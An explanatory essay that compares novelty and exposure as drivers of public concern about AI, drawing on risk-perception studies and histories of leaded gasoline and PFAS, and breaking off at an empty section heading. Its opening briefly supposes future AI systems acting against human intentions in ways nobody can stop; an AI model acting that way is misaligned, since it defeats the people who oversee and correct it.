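# Does public concern about AI harms follow novelty or actual exposure?

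## How people judge risks and how exposure is measured

Psychologists who study risk perception look at how people judge dangers and how closely those judgments match actual harm. The two often differ. Fox-Glassman and Weber noted in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) that cars kill and injure many more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. A common explanation is that people fear what is new and strange and get used to what is familiar, regardless of how much harm each does.

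The same explanation might apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Many people now encounter AI in ordinary ways, such as when they ask a chatbot for marriage advice or when a landlord's software scores their rental application. They also hear about AI systems that might one day act against human intentions in ways nobody can stop. If concern follows novelty, people focus on these possible future systems and overlook the chatbots and scoring software, whereas if it follows exposure, they worry most about the systems they deal with.

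Exposure means how many people encounter a hazard, how often and how heavily. Novelty means how new and strange the hazard seems to the public, regardless of how much harm it does. The question is hard to test because a hazard can be high in both. Chatbots, for example, are new and widely used, so worry about them fits either explanation. Hazards that are widespread but familiar, or strange but rare, are better for telling the two explanations apart.

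### What makes a hazard seem risky

The standard method for studying these judgments dates from the 1970s. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) questioned 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some respondents judged benefits. The others ranked the items by the danger of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice the risk. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be.

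The respondents also rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine traits: whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people at risk understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether skill and care can prevent the harm, whether the risk is new or old, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

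Hazards that people rate as new also tend to be rated as poorly understood and slow to cause harm. Researchers used factor analysis, which summarizes many correlated scores with a few underlying ones, to reduce the nine traits to two factors, later called dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk when people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. It scores high on unknown risk when they see it as new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. The two factors were less distinct at first. In the 1978 data, the rating for gut-level dread was tied about equally to both, and lack of control became part of the dread factor only in later studies, including Slovic's in 1987.

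The unknown factor, which includes newness, barely predicted the risk scores, though it should have if people mainly feared new things. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, uses the answers of 95 laypeople to measure how closely each trait tracked perceived risk across the 30 hazards. In the table, 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. The signs are left out because they depend on which way each scale ran.

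| Trait | Correlation with perceived risk |
|---|---|
| Fatal consequences | .71 |
| Dread | .68 |
| Kills many at once | .30 |
| Understanding among those at risk | .24 |
| Scientific understanding | .24 |
| Delay before harm | .09 |
| Controllability | .07 |
| Newness | .05 |
| Voluntariness | .05 |

With only 30 hazards, a correlation of .3 can easily arise by chance, so only the top two rows are strong evidence. Newness was almost irrelevant to perceived risk. Demand for protection followed the same pattern. Perceived risk correlated .81 with how much safer people wanted a hazard to be, and the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the more strictly people wanted it regulated. Experts mostly judged riskiness by expected deaths per year instead, and people have long disputed whether policy should follow the experts' rankings or the public's.

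Dread explains fairly well why a group rates nuclear power as riskier than bicycles, but much less well why one person fears the local reactor and a neighbor doesn't. When Slovic and colleagues compared individuals' ratings of one hazard at a time, the correlation between dread and perceived risk averaged only .19.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The order of the 30 risks had hardly changed since 1978 (a rank correlation of .83). Nuclear power had extreme scores on both factors in 1978. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of 30 on unknown risk, but it still had the second-highest risk score, behind handguns. People still did not see nuclear power as safe after 35 years of getting used to it, which is some evidence against the view that its novelty was what initially frightened them. The comparison is rough because the samples were small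 and of different kinds.

Some evidence points the other way. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight traits constant, a hazard rated one point newer on the seven-point scale scored about 14 points higher on perceived risk, where actual scores ranged from 17 to 77. But a hazard also scored about 17 points lower for each point less that the people at risk understood it. These effects largely cancel because new hazards are mostly the ones people don't understand (the two ratings correlated at .86). When the researchers replaced the nine traits with the two factors, a higher score on unknown risk went with lower perceived risk, and this effect was about as large as the increase that went with dread. Nine overlapping ratings of 30 hazards can't settle the question, and this list is poorly suited to testing novelty because by 2013 respondents placed only nuclear power on the new side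 of the scale's midpoint.

### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

Unfamiliarity matters much more once something goes wrong. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, killed nobody at the time, and experts expected it to cause few if any cancer deaths later. Despite this low toll, regulators tightened the rules for the whole industry, operators worldwide ran their reactors less, and new reactors became more expensive to build.

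Slovic and colleagues proposed that people treat an accident as evidence about the future. If a reactor fails in a way its engineers had not foreseen, the engineers understand it less well than everyone had assumed, and worse accidents may follow. An accident's signal value is how much people learn from it about the risk of similar or larger ones.

To test the idea, the researchers had 21 women rate ten invented accidents. Five arose from familiar processes, such as a bus skidding on ice, killing 27 people, or two jumbo jets colliding on a runway, killing 600. The other five suggested a fault that could recur, such as a steering failure in a new model of car that kills three people, or a partial meltdown that releases radiation only inside the plant and kills one. The women's ratings of grief and suffering followed the number of deaths. The death toll made no difference to their ratings of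 how worried they would be, how many people ought to hear about the accident, or how much effort and money should go into preventing another. Those ratings followed how informative the accident was.

In a second study, 78 students judged how strongly an accident that took one or two lives would serve as a warning, for each of 30 hazards. Their answers correlated .58 with dread, .71 with unknown risk and .92 with the two combined. These are small samples, and the accidents were hypothetical. Still, the unknown factor does little to raise a hazard's ranking in the table above, but it has a large effect on how people react when an accident happens.

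Part of that reaction is sound reasoning. Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested estimating the chance of an event as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is how often it has happened in n trials. Suppose a new kind of vehicle has made 1,000 trips without a fatal crash. The estimate is 1/1,002, or about 0.1% per trip. If the next trip ends in a fatal crash, the estimate rises to 2/1,003, or about 0.2%. If buses have had 100 fatal crashes in a million trips, one more crash raises their estimate from about 101 in a million to about 102 in a million. One crash therefore doubles the estimate for the new vehicle but raises the estimate for buses by only about 1%, so worrying more about the new vehicle's crash is not an error.

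Public concern can still go well beyond what the evidence supports. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why risks that technical experts rate as minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects. They looked for the answer in how psychological, social and cultural processes act on a hazard after the event.

### Burden and the prevention paradox

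None of these ratings measures how much harm a hazard does. For that the usual quantity is burden, or total harm:

burden = people exposed × added chance of harm to each × severity of the harm

Two hypothetical hazards cause the same illness. A household product reaches 100 million people and raises each user's yearly chance of the illness by 1 in 20,000. A factory solvent reaches 20,000 workers and raises each worker's yearly chance by 1 in 50. Each patient loses two years of healthy life.

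- Product: 100,000,000 × 1/20,000 = 5,000 cases a year, and 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 healthy years lost.
- Solvent: 20,000 × 1/50 = 400 cases a year, and 400 × 2 = 800 healthy years lost.

Each worker runs 400 times the added risk of each user, but the product does more than twelve times as much harm in total. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. This is called the prevention paradox because people can have little incentive to support the measures that would prevent the most cases. A ban on the solvent would spare 400 people a year. Changing the product to remove a tenth of its added risk would spare 500, but it would lower each user's chance of falling ill by only 1 in 200,000, so hardly any user has a reason to campaign for it.

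Rose's pattern is possible but not guaranteed. Suppose instead that the product's danger falls mostly on a million heavy users, who each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, while the other 99 million users face a risk of 1 in a million. The heavy users would then suffer 1,000 cases and everybody else 99, and a warning to heavy users would be the sensible policy. Estimating the total harm means calculating it for each group and adding the results. The total number of users is therefore a weak measure of exposure, since it leaves out how often and how heavily people use the product. Toxicologists can often measure a dose in blood. For software, the closest equivalents are hours of use, or the number of decisions a system makes about a person and how serious the consequences of each are.

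The added chance of harm is usually the hardest term to estimate. If researchers followed 10,000 users of the household product for a year, they should expect it to cause half a case, too few to distinguish from none. So a large burden can go unnoticed for a long time. A billion people exposed to something harmless have a burden of zero, so it is just as easy to overestimate a burden by looking only at exposure.

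Death records also miss catastrophes that haven't happened. An event with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected burden of 8,000 deaths a year, but it adds nothing to the records unless it happens. The probability is hard to estimate because there is no series of past cases to base it on.

### What people think kills, and what the news covers

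Good records exist for ordinary causes of death, and psychologists have used them to check how accurately the public judges their relative frequency. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters. They asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill someone in the United States, and how many times more likely it was.

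Some of the errors were large. Strokes killed almost twice as many people as all accidents together, but only 20% of the students chose stroke as the more common cause of death. Most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which actually killed about 20 times as many. Disease killed 15 times as many people as accidents, but the students judged the two about equally common. Across the experiments, people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones.

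The researchers suspected that the main cause was the availability heuristic, the idea from psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most Americans have seen footage of a tornado but few have seen anybody die of asthma, so tornadoes come to mind more easily.

People had some idea of how common different causes of death are. Given two causes, they usually picked the more common one when it killed at least twice as many people as the other. When another group estimated yearly deaths directly, their average estimates correlated about .9 with the real figures. But a high correlation is easier to reach over a range this wide, since the most common cause kills more than 800,000 times as many people as the rarest.

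Lichtenstein and colleagues also went through a year of a local daily newspaper. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, yet the paper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times the space. Nineteen of the 41 causes of death they studied, including diabetes and breast cancer, never appeared. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published a fuller newspaper study in 1979. They counted about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases combined, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long. *Charting Death*, a web project on the same subject, quotes a passage from their paper that puts disease deaths at almost 1,000 times homicide deaths, whereas the rates in Lichtenstein and colleagues' list give a ratio of about 92. With either ratio, there is a large mismatch between coverage and deaths.

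Newer studies draw on far bigger archives. Calvin Isch, a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, compared monthly deaths from 14 causes with newspaper articles from several major American publishers between 1999 and 2020, according to Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news*. Chronic diseases account for 70% of American deaths, but the papers gave far more coverage to sensational risks such as homicide and terrorism. In the most recent comparison, Our World in Data set official American death figures for 2023 against articles in the news database Media Cloud. It included the 12 leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdose and terrorism, which together account for 76% of that year's deaths, according to the Kahn Longevity Center's *Does the News Accurately Report on Causes of Death in the USA?* In the New York Times, the Washington Post and on Fox News, homicide and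 overdose got more coverage than their share of deaths, while cancer and heart disease got less, according to FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025).

As FlowingData observed, news is about what is out of the ordinary, and few readers want to hear that the death rate is the same as yesterday's. Coverage follows events, so even a large harm gets little coverage if it is steady.

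Textbooks have said for decades that skewed news gives people skewed beliefs. Pachur (2024) tested this claim in *The perception of dramatic risks*. He looked for every replication of the 1978 study and found two, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both media coverage and people's judgments for at least half of the original causes of death. He sorted the causes into dramatic ones, such as floods and homicide, and undramatic ones, such as diabetes and stroke, and compared each cause's rank in media coverage and in people's judgments with its actual rank.

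The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the original American respondents reliably overestimated them. When Pachur pooled the data, he found evidence that people's estimates were not distorted in this way. His further analyses suggested that people rely more on deaths among those they know than on what they read. He had only three datasets, and comparing ranks can miss errors of size. Even so, a finding that newspapers neglect a harm is not evidence that the public underrates it. Correct beliefs about deaths also don't determine how afraid people are. Slovic and colleagues found that laypeople's estimates of yearly deaths roughly agreed with the technical figures, but their judgments of "risk" differed from their own estimates.

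### Four measures of attention

Anyone who says the public ignores a harm ought therefore to say what kind of attention is missing. There are at least four.

Stated concern is the worry people report when a pollster asks about a named harm. It is the easiest kind to collect and the easiest to inflate, because the question puts the harm in the respondent's mind. Slovic and colleagues report that people expressed concern about threats to future generations when surveys asked about them, but nobody raised the subject when Timothy Earle and Michael Lindell let respondents describe the dangers of industrial plants in their own words. Respondents also don't have to choose among harms, so one person can report being very worried about ten at once.

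Issue priority is how high people rank a problem among public problems. One problem can move up only if another moves down, so this is a harder test of concern than asking people how worried they are. Someone who tells a pollster that fake AI videos are very worrying may still rank them well below rent and hospital bills.

News coverage is the number of articles or the amount of space a harm receives. It measures what editors choose to publish. Given Pachur's result, it is an uncertain guide to what readers think.

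Worry doesn't always lead to action, meaning votes, lawsuits and laws. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, but on average wanted them hardly any safer. They gave cars a score of 50 and wanted them nearly eight times safer. The handgun average may hide a national split over guns, but the pattern across hazards also changed. In 1978, the hazards people thought riskiest were also the ones they most wanted to make safer. By 2013, that link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

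Action also depends on whether people can find out what harmed them. The 400 workers with the solvent illness have the same employer, were exposed to the same chemical and very likely have the same lawyer. The product's 5,000 patients are scattered among 100 million users, and if the illness has other causes too, none of them can be sure the product caused it.

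## Leaded gasoline

Tetraethyl lead harmed people both at work, as the factory solvent did, and in daily life, as the household product did. Oil companies added it to gasoline for most of the twentieth century. In the 1920s it poisoned hundreds of factory workers, and some died so violently that their deaths made front pages around the world. It then reached nearly everyone in much smaller doses, and for about forty years few people objected.

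The companies wanted leaded gasoline because the engines of the time knocked, meaning the fuel burned unevenly and wasted power. In December 1921, researchers under Thomas Midgley at General Motors found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline stopped the knocking for about a penny a gallon. General Motors had also studied alcohol, which stopped knocking when it made up 10–20% of the fuel, but the researchers expected lead to earn more, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005). The new fuel went on sale in February 1923 under the name Ethyl.

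Experts had objected before leaded gasoline went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, then asked DuPont, a part-owner of General Motors, whether the companies had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that they had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data. These exchanges took place in private letters, and leaded gasoline caused no public controversy during its first 20 months on the market, when it was newest.

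### The alarm of 1924

Between October 26 and 30, 1924, five of the 49 men who made tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey died. Another 35 developed palsies, tremors and hallucinations, as the historians Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985). Reporters soon learned of earlier deaths at General Motors and DuPont plants. In all, at least 17 men died.

Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counted 124 articles on the affair in seven New York dailies over the next 15 months. He found no evidence of the panic or wild stories that industry histories blame on the press. The papers mostly printed one side's claims and then the other's. New York City banned the fuel for more than three years, and Philadelphia, New Jersey and many other places banned it for shorter periods.

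Some of the first warnings were wrong. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an expert on poison gas, told newspapers that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania in passers-by. He thought drivers would carry pure tetraethyl lead in a second tank, but filling stations sold it diluted about 1,000 to one. Henderson corrected himself within days and warned of a slower danger from exhaust, which he calculated would drop 300 pounds of lead dust a day on Fifth Avenue alone. Midgley didn't dispute the figure but said the dust would wash away.

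The companies already had a government study to cite. General Motors had paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust, on condition that the Bureau gave no progress reports to the press. By August 1924 the contract also required the Bureau to get approval for anything it published from the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. The Bureau released its reassuring results the day after the fifth Bayway worker died. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and one of the country's leading experts on lead, pointed out that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

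### The 1925 conference and the committee

On May 20, 1925, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming brought more than 100 people from industry, labor and the universities to Washington. The companies argued that the country needed the additive to save oil, that any great advance carries some risk, and that the men who died had been careless. Hamilton answered that factories were the easier part of the problem. An employer may be able to control conditions in one plant, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel "before the public and the government awaken to the situation."

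Most of the public health officials disagreed with them and wanted proof of harm before a ban. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that if the fuel was dangerous, 27 months of sales should already have produced some poisonings. That argument is reasonable for a poison that acts within days but weak for one that builds up in the body over years, as doctors already knew lead did. Hayhurst's colleagues didn't know that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl.

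Even so, the critics won something. Ethyl stopped sales until a committee of university scientists could investigate, and the halt lasted more than nine months. The committee compared five groups of men, 252 in all, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Chauffeurs using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Chauffeurs using unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded gasoline | 57 |
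| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Factory workers heavily exposed to lead dust | 61 |

Only 134 of the men had worked with leaded gasoline, for about two years at most, and the study included no children. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban at that time, and sales resumed. Its members knew the study could detect little, and they wrote that longer use might cause less obvious chronic disease. They urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to keep investigating, but the government never carried out those studies, and Ethyl did its own instead.

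### Fifty years of growing exposure

News coverage fell off after the conference, just as exposure began to climb. From 1930 to 1976, about 90% of American gasoline contained lead. Use peaked in 1973 at about 200,000 tons of lead a year. By then hardly anyone remembered the first dispute. According to Kovarik, none of the lawyers who went to court over leaded gasoline in 1974 knew about that dispute. In 1984 the New York Times described Chicago's ban as the first of its kind, though it had covered city and state bans in the 1920s.

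Part of the reason is that one man, Robert Kehoe, ran most of the research. He was both a professor at the University of Cincinnati and the medical director of Ethyl. He taught that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body gets rid of it, and that it does no harm below a threshold. He had volunteers eat or breathe lead and looked for the level at which a physical examination would show something wrong. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood (µg/dL) for adults and 60 for children, and doctors diagnosed lead poisoning by those numbers until 1980.

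With cutoffs that high, a doctor would miss nearly all of the harm. A child with a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL would easily have passed Kehoe's test, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now flags children at 3.5. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that in a national survey between 1976 and 1980, almost 80% of American children aged six months to five years had levels above 10 µg/dL, and 99.8% had levels above 5.

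McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded gasoline had lowered the IQs of living Americans by a total of about 824 million points, according to *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*. As children, more than 170 million of the Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead above the level of clinical concern. The average loss across roughly 320 million people is about 2.6 points, which is too small for parents to notice in their own child.

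A loss of 2.6 IQ points per child is large across a population. If a group of children would otherwise have had an average IQ of 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the loss raises the share scoring below 70, a common cutoff for intellectual disability, from about 2.3% to about 3.4%. That is 11 more children in every thousand, an example of Rose's prevention paradox, and nobody can tell which 11. Many studies still called effects of this kind clinically insignificant decades later, as Holtcamp (2012) pointed out in *Brain Tax*.

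### What ended it

The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech who was measuring lead in meteorites to find the age of the Earth. He kept getting false readings because lead had contaminated everything in his laboratory, including his hair. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe had treated the amount of lead in ordinary people as natural, but Patterson's work implied that it was mostly pollution. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could refute it. Both men testified at the same Senate hearings in 1966. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job.

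Researchers also needed better instruments, because laboratories could not widely measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren, because teeth keep a record of past exposure that blood doesn't. The more lead the teeth held, the worse the children did at school, even after the researchers allowed for social class and other differences. Two inquiries into Needleman's work ended in his favor. The first came after a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, and a law firm representing Ethyl later prompted the second.

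Regulators acted before most of this evidence existed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed a health-based limit on lead in gasoline in February 1972, when few scientists would publicly support one, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The first convincing evidence that fairly low lead exposure reduces IQ came in 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*.

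Efforts to reduce smog also helped end the use of leaded gasoline. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 90% cuts in three exhaust pollutants, none of which was lead. General Motors planned to meet the targets with catalytic converters, but lead ruins the platinum inside them. So the company that had introduced leaded gasoline needed to get rid of it, for reasons that had little to do with the harm lead does to children's brains.

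In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead step by step from an average of 2.2 grams per gallon. Ethyl sued and won in 1974. In 1976 the full appeals court reversed that ruling and held that the law was precautionary, so the agency did not have to prove actual harm before regulating. Henderson had argued for much the same rule in 1925. The limit reached 0.1 grams per gallon in January 1986. Children's average blood lead fell from 13.7 µg/dL in 1976 to 3.2 in 1994, according to *Diabetes and Exposure to Environmental Lead (Pb)*. Blood lead also fell in other countries as they stopped using leaded gasoline. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in July 2021.

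### Deaths from lead today

Lead from gasoline is still in city soil and in the bones of people who grew up breathing it, and other sources such as battery recycling, paint, pipes and cookware add more. WHO's *Lead poisoning* (2026) attributes more than 3.5 million deaths in 2023 to lead, mostly from heart disease and strokes, using a figure from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana had earlier estimated 5.5 million deaths for 2019, more than six times a previous estimate, WYSO (2023) reported.

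These totals are much less certain than the evidence on children. Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* concludes that the 5.5 million figure is probably right, but the causal evidence is weaker for heart disease than for children's cognition. *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*, a position paper from the European Society of Hypertension, is more critical and rejects an earlier estimate of 412,000 American deaths a year as inflated. That estimate relied on blood samples from 1988 to 1994 and ignored how far blood lead fell afterwards. An analysis of 34,806 Americans examined between 1999 and 2020 found no link between blood lead and deaths from all causes.

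Blood lead may be the wrong measure, though, because it mostly reflects recent exposure. The research behind the 3.5 million figure used bone lead, which accumulates over a lifetime and did not peak worldwide until around 2001, according to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*. Among more than 42,000 American adults, the risk of dying from heart disease was 16% higher at 10 micrograms of lead per gram of bone than at preindustrial levels, and 41% higher at 25 micrograms. The researchers could not assign deaths to particular sources, but they thought past gasoline use explained much of the long-term burden.

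Lead would be a neglected problem even if its death toll were much lower. Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds* puts lead deaths at 1.5 million a year and philanthropic spending on lead before 2024 at only about $15 million a year. That is about $10 per death, and less than 1% of what goes to diseases with similar burdens, such as malaria and tuberculosis. Coefficient Giving raises money for lead work, so it has a reason to stress the gap. The $15 million also excludes government spending.

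The Lead Exposure Action Fund, which Coefficient Giving manages, began in 2024 with $20 million from the foundation Good Ventures and more than $80 million from other donors. Its first year of grants more than tripled the world's philanthropic spending on lead. Bloomberg Philanthropies started its own program in 2025, and in February 2026 the nonprofit Pure Earth (2026) announced a multi-year grant for work with governments in more than 20 countries. In the United States, however, the Trump administration laid off staff in CDC divisions that worked on lead poisoning in April 2025, according to *Trump admin guts CDC's climate and environment offices* (Wittenberg and Borst, 2025). The CDC had estimated that about 500,000 American children under six had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood, but the steep fall in blood lead levels since the 1970s has encouraged the belief that the problem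 is over.

### Was it novelty that people feared?

The dates seem to fit the claim that concern follows novelty. Concern about leaded gasoline peaked less than two years after the fuel went on sale, when only a small part of the country used it, and was weak in the decades when nearly every car ran on it.

Novelty alone had caused little concern, however. The public ignored leaded gasoline for 20 months and reacted when workers died. Doctors had known for generations that lead poisoned painters and printers, and the companies treated that familiarity as a threat. The unfamiliar name Ethyl was more reassuring than "lead." A Bureau of Mines official explained that his staff left the word "lead" out of internal letters in case of leaks, because it was "apt to prejudice somewhat against its use."

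The public was right to be alarmed, but partly for the wrong reason. The Bayway deaths showed that breathing concentrated vapor at work could kill, which is weak evidence about exhaust from fuel diluted 1,000 to one. Henderson and Hamilton later made a better argument, about small doses of a cumulative poison over many years. No dramatic event drew attention to that argument, and it dropped out of the news once the committee had reported.

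The committee's conclusion from 252 men was understandable. The larger mistake was leaving the follow-up to the company that sold the additive. Better monitoring might still have missed the effect on IQ, since nobody could yet measure small amounts of lead reliably, but it probably would not have missed everything. In 1961 the Public Health Service tested air and blood in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Cincinnati, and found high lead levels in many of the people it examined. Cincinnati was one of the two cities where the committee had tested chauffeurs and garage workers 36 years earlier.

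## PFAS, the "forever chemicals"

Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson publicly argued against leaded gasoline and lost. Nobody made a similar public case against PFAS for about half a century, because most of the evidence of harm was in the manufacturers' files.

PFAS, short for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals that contain chains of carbon and fluorine atoms. Manufacturers have produced them since the 1940s for non-stick pans, stain-proof fabric, food packaging and firefighting foam. The carbon–fluorine bond is one of the strongest in chemistry, so heat, oil, water, sunlight and bacteria do little to it. Many PFAS also dissolve in water, so they move from landfills and firefighting training grounds into rivers and wells, and stay there.

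People excrete the best-known PFAS very slowly. Scientists have mostly studied two: PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon and called C8, and PFOS, which 3M produced. By 1994 DuPont had worked out that a person takes 1.5 to 3 years to clear half the C8 in their blood. Male rats take 7 to 9 days. Anyone who takes in the same small amount every day accumulates the chemical until the daily loss equals the daily intake. The body then holds a number of daily doses equal to about 1.44 times the half-life in days. With a half-life of two years, a person accumulates about 1,050 daily doses. A male rat accumulates about 12, so the same daily dose leaves roughly 90 times as much in a person.

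About 97% of Americans have PFAS in their blood, and about half of the country's tap water contains them, according to Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once*. Euronews (2026) reported that several EU commissioners and European ministers took blood tests and all tested positive. The blood results count any detectable amount, however small, but the typical level of PFOS, one of the PFAS, has fallen in the CDC's national blood surveys. It dropped from about 30 micrograms per liter of blood serum in 1999–2000 to about 4 in 2017–2018, after 3M had stopped making it.

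### What the companies knew

DuPont and 3M made most of the early PFAS. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared published research with 39 internal company documents from 1961 to 2006. The lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained the documents by suing DuPont.

| Year | What company staff recorded |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Teflon materials enlarge rats' livers at low doses, and workers should handle them "with extreme care" |
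| 1970 | C8 is "highly toxic when inhaled" |
| 1978 | 60% of 31 exposed workers had borderline liver results |
| 1979 | Two dogs died two days after a single dose of a C8 salt |
| 1981 | Two babies from eight workers' pregnancies had birth defects |
| 1990 | Rats given C8 developed testicular tumors |
| 1994 | Prostate cancer may have increased at a 3M plant |

3M's researchers had also found PFOS and PFOA in fish in the 1970s, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*.

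Some of these findings prove little on their own, and eight pregnancies is a very small sample. But if about 3% of babies have a serious birth defect, two or more cases in eight would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. That was a strong reason to follow more pregnancies, especially since 3M had seen eye defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to C8, presented this as a precaution, and told employees it knew of no birth defects that C8 had caused at the company.

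DuPont handled its liver results in much the same way. When workers near Teflon had elevated liver enzymes at nearly four times the rate of other employees, the company had two laboratories rerun the samples. It then adopted the wider of the two laboratories' definitions of normal.

Outsiders had little information about the toxicity of these chemicals. Gaber and colleagues searched for papers on the subject from 1940 to 2002 and got 595 results, only 66 of them from before 1980. A few papers contained warnings. Doctors had described a flu-like illness in workers who smoked cigarettes contaminated with Teflon, and 3M's medical director reported in 1980 that fluorochemicals stayed in workers' blood, but concluded that they did no harm.

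Gaber and colleagues think the companies relied more on silence than on spreading doubt. An archive of 39 documents from one lawyer's cases can't show how often the companies shared what they knew, and it may miss other tactics. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* describes internal industry documents that set out a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS.

### How outsiders found out

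Wilbur Tennant's cattle were dying on his farm near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and in the late 1990s he hired Bilott to sue DuPont. The company had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA, and the chemical had reached the Ohio River and local water supplies. The lawsuit forced DuPont to hand over its files. In 2001 Bilott sent regulators a 972-page submission asking them to act on PFOA, as Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues recount in *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution*.

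By then 3M had told the EPA that it was finding PFOS in people's blood and had announced that it would stop making the chemical. The EPA pursued both companies for failing to report what they knew. DuPont paid $10.25 million, the largest penalty of its kind the agency had ever obtained, and spent another $6.2 million on environmental projects. At the time, it was earning about $1 billion a year in revenue from PFOA. 3M paid $1.5 million without admitting a violation.

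People who had drunk the water brought a separate case against DuPont. In the settlement, the company agreed to pay for a study by three independent epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel. It also agreed not to dispute, in later lawsuits by these residents, that C8 could cause any disease the panel linked to it.

In 2005 and 2006, 69,030 people from the affected water districts gave health histories, and nearly all of them gave blood. Their typical PFOA level was about 33 micrograms per liter, more than six times the national figure. The panel estimated each person's yearly exposure from the plant's emissions and their past addresses, then checked whether disease became more common as exposure rose. Doses varied widely within the region, so the panel could make a comparison that is hard to make nationally, because almost every American has some PFAS in their blood.

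In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported a probable link, meaning one more likely than not, between C8 and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link with many other conditions, including stroke and type 2 diabetes. More than 3,500 people brought injury claims after these findings, and the settlements came to $670.7 million.

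National attention came later still. The New York Times Magazine ran a long article on Bilott in January 2016. Joseph Allen, a public health researcher at Harvard, coined the name "forever chemicals" in a Washington Post article in 2018. *Dark Waters*, a film with Mark Ruffalo as Bilott, came out in 2019. The name probably helped draw attention, because "PFOA" means nothing to most readers, whereas "forever chemicals" suggests a hazard that people can't control or get rid of, and lack of control is one of the traits that make up dread.

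Americans had been cooking with Teflon for more than fifty years by then, so the alarm came from new information, not a new product. From 1961 until about 2000, the companies knew of possible harm and the public did not, so people could not worry about their exposure. After that, anyone who looked could find the main facts, but wide attention took about another 15 years. Habits of news coverage and public psychology explain little of the first 40 years but may explain much of the second delay, though the panel's results also did not appear until 2011.

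### Why nobody had to test them

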